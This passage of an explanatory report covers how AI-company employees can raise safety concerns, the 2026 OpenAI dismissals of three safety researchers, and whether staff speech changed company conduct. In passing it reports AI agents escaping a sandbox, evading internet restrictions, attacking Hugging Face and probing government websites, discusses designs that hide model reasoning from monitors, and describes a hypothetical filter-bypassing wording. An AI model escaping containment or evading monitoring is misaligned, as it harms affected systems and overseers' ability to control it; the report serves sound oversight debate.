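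AIWI gives the example of Tom, who works at the fictional Omega AI Labs and notices that it does not publish its model test results. He first asks whether "my lab" should publish them. AIWI helps him turn this into a question about how any lab should decide whether to publish, and what leading labs have done. Over three weeks, AIWI gathers answers from researchers, and Tom uses them to argue for a policy change inside his company.

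Tom reveals none of his employer's secrets, and the experts might have told him that the practice was normal. *Launching Third Opinion*, the post that announced the service, points out that without it people may leak an issue publicly just to find out whether it matters. Tom has to trust AIWI and the security of his own computer. AIWI doesn't guarantee that he will stay anonymous or that the answers are correct.

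The service's main weakness is that the details Tom leaves out may be the ones that matter. An expert can describe a sound test but cannot say whether Tom's company ran one. Three weeks is also too long if the launch is next week.

An employee who is still worried needs to talk to someone who can hear the facts. AIWI, which still offered the service in mid-2026, refers such employees to organisations that can receive confidential information under legal privilege. AIWI's *Contact Hub* acknowledges that most of these organisations lack AI expertise and offers to provide it.

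Psst.org, a British nonprofit, offers a digital safe where employees can deposit information and get help without becoming full whistleblowers. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes it as a way to reach people who are waiting for a colleague to speak first. Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive, waited like this for many months. Depositing information discloses more than asking a question does, because the employee gives the information itself to someone else.

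Beri and Baker propose that a government whistleblower office for AI include an advice body that would tell employees whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. That can be hard to judge before a company has released a system.

### Telling a lawyer or a regulator in confidence

Investigators may need details that a public warning should omit. Since 2016 the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer, or to a federal, state or local official, without liability under trade secret law. They must do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court documents filed under seal, which the public cannot see. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer there to a reporting policy. Otherwise,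 they cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee they failed to tell.

The immunity has large gaps, however:

- An employee who warns of a lawful danger does not suspect a violation of law, so she is not covered.
- The immunity is from trade secret law, and the text does not expressly rule out a claim that she broke her contract.
- It does not stop her employer from firing her, which is a matter for other statutes.
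- It does not excuse unlawful access, such as breaking into files she has no right to open.
- It names only American officials, so an engineer in California who sent a trade secret to the EU could not rely on it.

The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can submit a report with documents, then answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, without giving their names. Pingen (2026) writes in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that the office should confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Employees who want to stay anonymous must avoid the Commission's separate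 *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and contact details.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which advised on the design, praises it but acknowledges that it cannot verify the protections in practice and that the office has yet to prove it can enforce the law.

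A confidential report keeps secrets from rivals if the regulator's own security is good. It also limits the damage from a false alarm, because few people hear about it. But the reporter has to trust officials to protect her identity and to act on her report, which they may lack the time or expertise to do. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC had only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips. At about 25,000 tips a year, each person would have at least 500 to sort. Even a regulator that meets a three-month deadline may respond after the model is on sale.

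### An independent body with technical expertise

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* proposes letting employees take concerns to an independent expert organisation. Saunders wants this organisation to be credible enough to announce that it has received confidential concerns and thinks a company is behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue, without giving the details. The secrets would stay with the experts, who could also dismiss a mistaken concern before it became public. This would work only if employees trusted the organisation's security and independence and the public trusted its judgement.

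No frontier AI company has published an anonymous route to such a body. The closest equivalent is METR's team at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, says that METR may publicly dispute these redactions and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team.

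An Anthropic employee can therefore describe a worrying test to METR, an outside group, without leaking anything. But Anthropic chose METR, and an employee who talks to it in the company's office is not anonymous.

Redactions can also leave the public with little to judge. In November 2026 METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a broader restriction than it had announced for the METR team in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list important evidence that it could not discuss.

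On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside reviewer can thus publicly question a company's safety claims without exposing its secrets, though readers have to take some of the reviewer's reasoning on trust.

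Contact with outside experts is risky for staff if the rules are unclear. Mikita Balesni, another of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, said the company had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with an outside researcher, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. He said investigators later asked to see his messages with that researcher. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Korbak wants companies to write specific rules for how staff may deal with auditors.

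### Going public

Public disclosure gives secrets the least protection, because nobody can take back a published fact. It can still protect people from a danger everyone else has ignored. The employee has to trust a journalist to understand the evidence and protect her identity. Nobody may believe her if she gives too little detail, but too much could help a rival or a criminal. If she is wrong, the company may be unable to prove it without revealing its own secrets. Anyone can go public today, but few American employees would have legal protection if they did.

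The letter's rule that staff should first try an adequate confidential process needs an exception for emergencies, because waiting 30 days for a reply makes no sense if the danger may arrive tomorrow.

### One test result at each step

Suppose a company claims publicly that its safeguards reliably stop its newest model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. But a researcher there has an internal test result showing that testers who worded their requests in a particular way got dangerous help in 30 of 100 attempts. The result is confidential, the design of the filter that failed is a trade secret, and malicious users could use the wording to get the same help.

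She should first find out which version of the model the testers used. If the company repaired the filter before launch, its claim may be true. If her manager refuses to tell her and asks her to drop the matter, she could take the following steps.

| Step | What she can say | What she must leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Question to outside experts | "How often can safeguards fail in tests before it is misleading to call them reliable?" | Her company, the result, the wording and the filter's design |
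| Her lawyer or a US official, in confidence | The public claim, the result and who can confirm it, plus the filter's design if an investigation of a suspected violation needs it | Copies of the model or its code, and any unrelated secrets |
| The EU AI Office | The public claim, the result and who can confirm it | The filter's design, if she works in the United States |
| Independent technical body | The result and, through a secure channel, the wording, so that experts can repeat the test | The filter's design, unless the company lets her share it |
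| The public | An internal test contradicts the company's claim, and the company has not corrected it | The wording, the filter's design and the test questions |

The audience gets larger as she goes down the table, but she doesn't need to give more detail. Officials and technical experts need the most detail because they have to check whether she is right.

The figure of 30 in 100 is a borderline case. Publishing it would make her warning harder to dismiss and would hardly help a rival, but it might encourage people to search for the wording. She should probably withhold the figure until the company has fixed the filter, unless the company refuses to fix it.

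If she went public alone, the company could reply that she had misunderstood the test, and readers could not tell who was right. A technical body that had repeated the test on the released model could say that the claim was false without publishing the wording. Such a body would address the danger of both leaks and false alarms, and most companies lack one, which is the most serious gap in the sequence.

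### When the secret is the danger

For this researcher, and probably for most others, the need for secrecy limits what she can publish but does not require her to stay silent. A public warning never needs to include model weights, code, a working attack or instructions for exploiting a security hole, so a right to warn can exclude them. Saunders told the Senate that OpenAI's access controls had been weak, but he did not explain how to get past them. For most other information, the need for secrecy is a reason to tell certain people before telling the public. A company's case for confidentiality is much weaker if it gives staff no independent person to tell, because it is then in effect asking them to stay silent.

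The objection is strongest when the secret is itself a dangerous technique. In 2026 some researchers worried that new architectures would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps, making them harder to monitor. An employee can argue against such designs in general terms, as Balesni did in his proposal. But if she reveals that her company has built one and that it works, rivals may copy it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called a news report about such a technique in the company's Astra model "confused", but he too was concerned about setting off a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

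A warning like this should go to experts in confidence. But Anthropic tells its staff not to share details of model architectures, even with METR, because it considers the risk of a leak too high. An American employee could take the secret to a government official, but the trade secret immunity would cover her only if she suspected a violation of law. Building a model that is hard to monitor may not be illegal.

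## What has happened to AI employees who spoke up?

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI named neither the researchers nor the organisation. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, one of the Journal's reporters then identified the three as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Much of what led up to the dismissals is undisputed, but the two sides give different reasons for them. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for pressing it on safety, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

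### What the three researchers did at OpenAI

In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Wang was a co-author.

The Journal's fullest account, which the Hindustan Times republished, describes their last months at the company. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

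Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. The scope of the inquiry caused friction. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak says he warned that METR would get too little access. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs. He and Korbak exchanged messages on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

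Wang wanted the whole industry to slow down and signed a petition asking the US government to "pace" AI development. The three researchers credit her with coining the term.

By their own accounts, Balesni and Korbak both had work reasons to talk to Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators later suspected of leaking the company's secrets.

### The leak investigation

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating a leak.

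Whoever the source was, the article probably helped outsiders ask better questions. Eight days after it appeared, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how it had assessed whether "opaque recurrence", the technique at issue, would affect oversight of its AI agents.

Later in September, OpenAI's security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. About a week later the company summoned them to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day of the first press report.

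OpenAI has not published its own record of those meetings, so the reasons in this table come from the people it dismissed.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first |
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
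| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI never removed access she had once needed for work; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access itself. This suggests the company objected to how she used that access, but the spokeswoman did not say so. Wang says she did not share the email's contents with anyone.

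### The disappearing messages

Some headlines suggest that OpenAI fired the researchers over disappearing messages. This claim goes back to a longer article later in October, in which the Journal reported that security officers had found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt.

Other outlets repeated the claim and sometimes changed it, so the number of articles is not evidence of independent confirmation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* attributes the setting to all three and says the report did not reveal whom they were messaging, although the Journal had named Greenblatt.

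Still, the basic claim is probably true of two of them. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages as a reason for firing them, and Korbak defends the setting as basic security practice in Silicon Valley. No published account shows that Wang used disappearing messages. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

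Korbak's account has also become more detailed. On 8 October he wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR and had given "no details on what I said or did or when". He later told the Journal that the company had complained about unsanctioned channels. The two statements may be compatible, since Greenblatt was working for METR, but Korbak did not indicate in the first that Signal was an issue.

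A researcher could use disappearing messages to guard against hackers or to hide a leak. Once the messages are gone, neither he nor OpenAI can use them to show whether he shared secrets.

### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

The three researchers sent a letter to OpenAI's board members and to its Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports. A research leader at the company responded to the letter in a memo to staff on 7 October, and the researchers published the letter on X the next day.

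The fired researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside experts. They also denied being the source for The Information. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives and acted "within the working norms of the time".

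The phrase about norms is compatible with a breach of the written rules. Staff at many companies use unapproved apps because everyone else does. If OpenAI tolerated this until it wanted to remove three critics, dismissing them could still be retaliation even if they broke the rules. If it had warned staff and enforced the rule consistently, the norms would be a poor excuse. Neither side has published the policy in force at the time, or evidence of how OpenAI applied it to others.

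CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied publicly on the morning of 9 October. The Indian Express (2026) reproduced the statement in full. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They said an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and agreed with the letter about monitoring and outside assessors.

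The company later told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also described a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India. It has not publicly said what information was involved, who received it or which rule each person broke.

A company can have decent reasons not to explain a dismissal publicly. The blogger thezvi doubts OpenAI's account in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but accepts that legal, ethical and practical considerations could make even a well-founded dismissal hard to explain. Describing the leak might reveal more of the secret, and employees have a right to some privacy. But privacy is no reason to withhold an explanation from the employees themselves. All three say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled.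 Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them and predicted that it would not.

### Reactions and consequences

Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, but it has since hired him, so it evidently still trusts him.

Former employees were less reserved. Girish Sastry, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that the company "throws around vague explanations" and expects people to forget. AIWI's Koch and his two co-authors argued that OpenAI should no longer be taken at its word, because it had disclosed several incidents involving its agents late or only after outsiders found them. That record is a good reason to ask OpenAI for evidence, but it is much weaker evidence about what three particular people did with confidential information.

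Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded to the first report with "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers". On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The deadline was 13 November. OpenAI is not known to have answered publicly, and the letter alone could not compel it to.

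None of the three researchers is known to have sued. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, but over the agents' attacks rather than employment, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He does blame an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. If the case goes far enough, it may reveal documents about how managers treated earlier warnings.

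The researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR has not come true. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September, and that former OpenAI safety researchers find them unacceptable.

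Under its terms, Apollo may not publish information it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against rumours, and Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But an employee who is the only witness to a bad decision cannot make her account public through Apollo unless OpenAI confirms it.

### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

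In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on its Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, citing The Information, said the firings followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had leaked.

*OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises the account Aschenbrenner later gave and warns that it is only one side of the story. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Aschenbrenner refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of staff signed it, so his refusal stood out. He also wrote a memo about what he considered terrible security at the company, and OpenAI reprimanded him for sharing it with the board after a major security incident. He says the company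 then looked for a reason to fire him and found one in a document he had shared with outsiders.

According to The Free Press Journal, he described it as a harmless brainstorming document that he had sent to three external researchers. He says it contained no confidential information and that sharing it was normal at OpenAI.

Aschenbrenner, at least, says OpenAI told him specifically that it fired him for sending a document. Outsiders could ask whether that deserved dismissal, but they would need to read the document to answer. The blogger thezvi thinks this openness made OpenAI look worse, and that the experience may have influenced how it handled the 2026 dismissals. If so, the company may have learned to say less, but this is speculation.

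The second case dates from January 2026. *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive after she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She had warned that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. OpenAI denies that her dismissal was related to her concerns. The order of events alone does not establish a connection, though the campaigners' wording suggests one. An executive whose job is to assess products will almost always have objected to something before being dismissed, whatever the reason for the dismissal.

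These cases make OpenAI's denials harder to accept without evidence, but counting them is not a reliable way to judge how the company treats employees who speak up. The people who tell their stories are those who believe their employer treated them unfairly, and the company rarely gives its own version in detail. Izmailov's case has attracted far less attention than Aschenbrenner's, although OpenAI fired both over alleged leaks.

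### Critics who kept their jobs

Many AI employees criticised the industry openly in 2026 without any reported punishment. Wang counted 1,386 signatories to the petition on pacing AI development and guessed they were 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier AI companies. Reporters covering the October dismissals mentioned no wider purge of signatories, though nobody appears to have checked how many still have their jobs.

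OpenAI also tolerated blunt criticism from the people it later dismissed. While he still worked there, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The researchers also wrote in their letter that, before the dismissals, staff could disagree openly and OpenAI encouraged them to consult outside experts.

This makes it unlikely that OpenAI fires people just for holding alarming opinions about AI. But signing a petition discloses nothing about the company, and it is hard to single out one of more than a thousand signatories. Balesni and Korbak did something potentially more threatening, because they discussed OpenAI's work directly with people who could investigate or publicly criticise it. A company might tolerate opinions and still punish staff who help outsiders check the facts.

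The best comparison would be with employees who also spoke often to METR or Redwood and kept their jobs. OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations, but it has not said whether any of them used Signal or pressed for more outside access as hard as Korbak did.

### Why retaliation is so hard to prove

A single act can be both a warning and a breach of policy. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example warns METR, an outside expert, that her managers cut a safety test short, and discloses confidential information in doing so. If the company fires her, its claim that she broke its rules and her claim that she lost her job for giving a warning will both be true.

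Judging the company's motive requires knowing how it treats people who break the same rule for a harmless purpose. The engineer's case would be strong if a colleague who sent METR equally confidential details to get help with a software problem received only a reminder of the rules, and weak if the company fired the colleague too. But the company holds the personnel records, and the colleague may never learn that their treatment matters to her case.

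All three dismissed researchers were outspoken about safety, but this is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, because an honest investigation into a leak about monitoring could easily have ended with the dismissal of three people who campaigned for monitoring. A leak investigation starts with people who knew the secret and talked to outsiders interested in it. Many of them would plausibly be outspoken, since safety advocates are the ones who talk to safety groups. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 20 people fitted that description and 15 of them were outspoken. An investigation that picked three of the 20 without regard to their opinions would pick three outspoken people about 40% of the time. If OpenAI had instead dismissed three people at random from its whole staff, and a tenth of the staff were outspoken, the chance that all three would be outspoken is about 0.1%.

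The timing is also inconclusive. Korbak says he had raised concerns about monitoring for months before OpenAI fired him. The investigation began after a news article about a confidential technique, which gives OpenAI an obvious reason for acting when it did. But a company looking for an excuse to fire him could also have used the article.

OpenAI may also have acted sincerely but wrongly. Balesni wrote that part of him hoped the explanation was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep" after a difficult summer. OpenAI had some reason to be nervous after the leak and, according to The Free Press Journal, the recent arrest of a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms. Investigators who found deleted messages between a suspected leaker and staff with access to secrets might have read too much into them. If so, the three suffered an injustice, but not necessarily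 retaliation, which would mean the company punished them for raising a concern.

When an employer gives its reasons only orally, it is harder to tell why an employee was dismissed. An employer that writes down a reason has to keep to it, and a court can compare it with emails from before the decision. After a conversation, the two sides may remember the emphasis differently, and the employer can add reasons later. Even where a statute such as SB 53 shifts much of the burden of proof to the company, the employee must first show that her warning contributed to the dismissal.

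OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty without publishing any secrets. It could let an investigator whom both sides trust read the policy, the investigation file, any written authorisation Balesni had to speak to Greenblatt, and any records of how the company treated other staff questioned about the leak. The investigator would publish only a conclusion.

### Fear among those who stayed

Whether the dismissals were retaliation depends on OpenAI's motive, but colleagues respond to what they believe that motive was. Even a fully justified dismissal can deter them from speaking up if they cannot tell what the dismissed employee did wrong.

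Suppose a researcher has $2 million in unvested equity and wants to talk to METR about a test that worries her. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the conversation will get her fired, her expected loss from talking is $100,000. If OpenAI told her that it had dismissed her colleagues for, say, sending model code to a stranger, she might think her own risk was near zero. If she knows only that it fired people who talked to METR, she may decide to say nothing.

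There is some evidence that AI employees are afraid to speak up, but it is thin. Wang worried that staff would be too scared to tell auditors "what's really going on", but this was a prediction. Korbak mentioned frightened former colleagues, but they have not spoken for themselves. In October, thezvi noted that current OpenAI employees had not commented on the dispute. They may have been afraid, but they may also have known no more than anyone else or agreed with the company.

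Surveys do not settle this question, because AIWI published no percentages from its survey of insiders, and no frontier AI company is known to have published a survey of its own staff on it. To measure the effect of the October dismissals, OpenAI would have needed to ask staff the same questions anonymously before and after them, and ideally to compare the change with any change at another company.

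OpenAI can still reduce the fear, whatever its reasons were. The researchers asked it to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". It could put in writing which apps staff may use, which subjects need approval and whether an approved conversation can later count against them. Written rules would also make future disputes easier to judge, because an employee who had followed them could prove it. Such rules have become more urgent since OpenAI let in four groups of assessors, who are supposed to learn how the company works partly by talking to its staff.

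## Has employee speech changed what AI companies do?

OpenAI gave up its restrictive exit agreements in May 2024, within a week of the press report that exposed them. No accident had forced the change and no regulator is known to have intervened, so publicity is by far the most likely reason. Later episodes are harder to interpret because employees usually spoke when the company was already under pressure from regulators, campaigners or its own accidents to make similar changes. Some companies also responded only with statements and did not change what they did.

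### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which kept control of the business that grew out of it. In December 2024 the company announced a plan that would have shifted control to the for-profit arm. Fortune reported that in April 2025 a group that included former employees asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene, arguing that the plan threatened the nonprofit's mission. State attorneys general supervise charities, so Bonta and his counterpart in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had power over the plan.

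A spokesperson answered that the nonprofit would be strengthened and that the new company would resemble Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The group replied that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed the letter worked at Anthropic.

About two weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The letter probably had less influence than the timing suggests. According to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, OpenAI dropped its plan after discussions with the two attorneys general and with nonprofit groups. Some of the pressure on OpenAI began long before the letter. The campaign group Public Citizen had asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status in January 2024, as Insurance Journal's *Group Wants California AG to Investigate OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status* (2024) reported.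 A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation argued that OpenAI had gradually weakened its nonprofit until it could no longer protect its charitable assets, as California law requires. Elon Musk, a co-founder, was also suing to stop the conversion.

The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, says the attorneys general's reviews took a year. The restructuring was completed in October 2025, so the reviews had probably begun before the former employees wrote. OpenAI might well have had to make concessions without the former employees' involvement. But a charge of abandoning the mission is harder to dismiss when it comes from people who worked on it than when it comes from other campaigners.

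The concession was real but partial. On 15 May 2025, after the reversal, OpenAI was still defending its restructuring in a letter to Bonta that called its charitable mission its "North Star" (OpenAI, 2025). Reader comments on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describe some of the final terms. The foundation owns 26% of the new company but appoints all its directors and can replace them at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. According to the memorandum with Bonta that one reader quotes, the committee already had that power, but the nonprofit must now give Bonta advance notice of any material change to it.

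OpenAI changed its legal structure as well as its language, but it is less clear that it became more careful. Nine people sat on both the foundation's and the company's boards when Christiano joined, so if the foundation had overruled the company, most of the directors doing so would have been overruling a board they also sat on. A power to halt releases would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face nine months after the restructuring, because the attack happened during an internal test.

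### "Pacing the Frontier"

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" when it launched in July 2026. Jasmine Wang later counted 1,386 signatures on what appears to be the same petition. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the signatories argued that industry, government and society may need the option to buy time to deal with emerging risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight. They also warned that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone.

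Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Its signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, two of Anthropic's founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Employees who signed alongside these leaders were hardly defying their employers, so the statement is not evidence that staff pressure changed management's minds, though staff may have persuaded them earlier. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed credit Wang with coining "pacing" in this sense, and two months later Amodei used the same idea in the title of an essay. That is modest evidence that an employee influenced how executives talk about the problem.

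A company gives up very little by asking for an option to slow down, because it never has to use the option. No company is known to have delayed a model because of the letter. The letter may still matter in a later dispute, since an executive who signed it would find it harder to tell staff that slowing down is unthinkable.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. For three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* reproduces. He accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". The post soon had millions of views.

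Coxon said he had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts genuine, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Coxon's post contained almost nothing that the public could check. An outsider could have guessed what Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, said in reply, but it was more informative because he leads alignment science at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, meaning a way to make an AI far more capable than people reliably do what they want. According to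 Insider.gr, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but was not on track to find one.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. The same day, Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, KJZZ reports.

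Both companies then changed their conduct to address this. Anthropic gave six METR employees broad access to its internal systems in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of assessors in November, on narrower terms. But neither company had promised to slow down unilaterally, which would have been closer to what Coxon wanted.

Coxon's resignation may not be what moved two chief executives within a week. Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier" two months earlier, and he and other Anthropic executives had repeatedly called on the industry to slow down. Both men may also have been reacting to the same events as Coxon. KJZZ reports that the attack on Hugging Face contributed to his decision to resign. In the full thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries in Turkish, Coxon wrote that warning shots like that attack had made pacing agreements between American AI companies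 more feasible.

Coxon probably affected the timing of Amodei's essay more than its content. Drafts of the essay would help settle this. If Amodei had written most of it before 8 September, the resignation at most gave him a reason to publish quickly. If he began it afterwards, Coxon deserves more credit. Coxon's later testimony cannot have prompted an essay that was already public, though it may have added to the pressure on both companies to keep their promises.

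David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI around the beginning of October seems to have achieved less. He accused the company of assessing and managing the risks of its models inadequately, but no known change followed. OpenAI was already under heavy criticism, so one more critic may have made little difference.

### Speech or accidents?

The training pauses of 2026 are the most expensive precautions covered here, and accidents explain them better than employee speech does. On 20 July, a day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model. According to KQED, the model had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. Coxon had not yet resigned by then. "Pacing the Frontier" had appeared, but it asked for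 an option to slow down rather than this particular pause.

In late September OpenAI paused training again. The Press Trust of India reported that it did so after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press connected the pause with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both explanations involve accidents. Coxon and Amodei had spoken by then, so public pressure might have made the company quicker to stop, but it had already paused training once without that pressure.

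Two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face, and later said that no extra security followed. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the attack. The danger was much the same both times, but by then it had embarrassed the company in public. The employees' warning was private, so nobody can know what effect the same email would have had if a newspaper had published it on its front page that spring.

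Accidents and employee speech can also reinforce each other. A company can call an accident unforeseeable if nobody is on record predicting it, but the two emails make that excuse much weaker. Employees who speak after an accident can also influence which remedy the company chooses, even if they did not cause it to act. OpenAI could have responded to the summer's events just by spending more on security, but it also agreed to let in outside assessors, which some of its safety staff had wanted.

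Employee speech seems to have worked without an accident first in two cases, the exit agreements and the restructuring, which concerned contracts and corporate control. In the two cases where training changed, something had already gone wrong. Four cases, all from OpenAI, are weak evidence of a pattern, but this is what one would expect if a company gives way more easily when doing so does not delay its models.

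### Speech that works through the state

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim yet.

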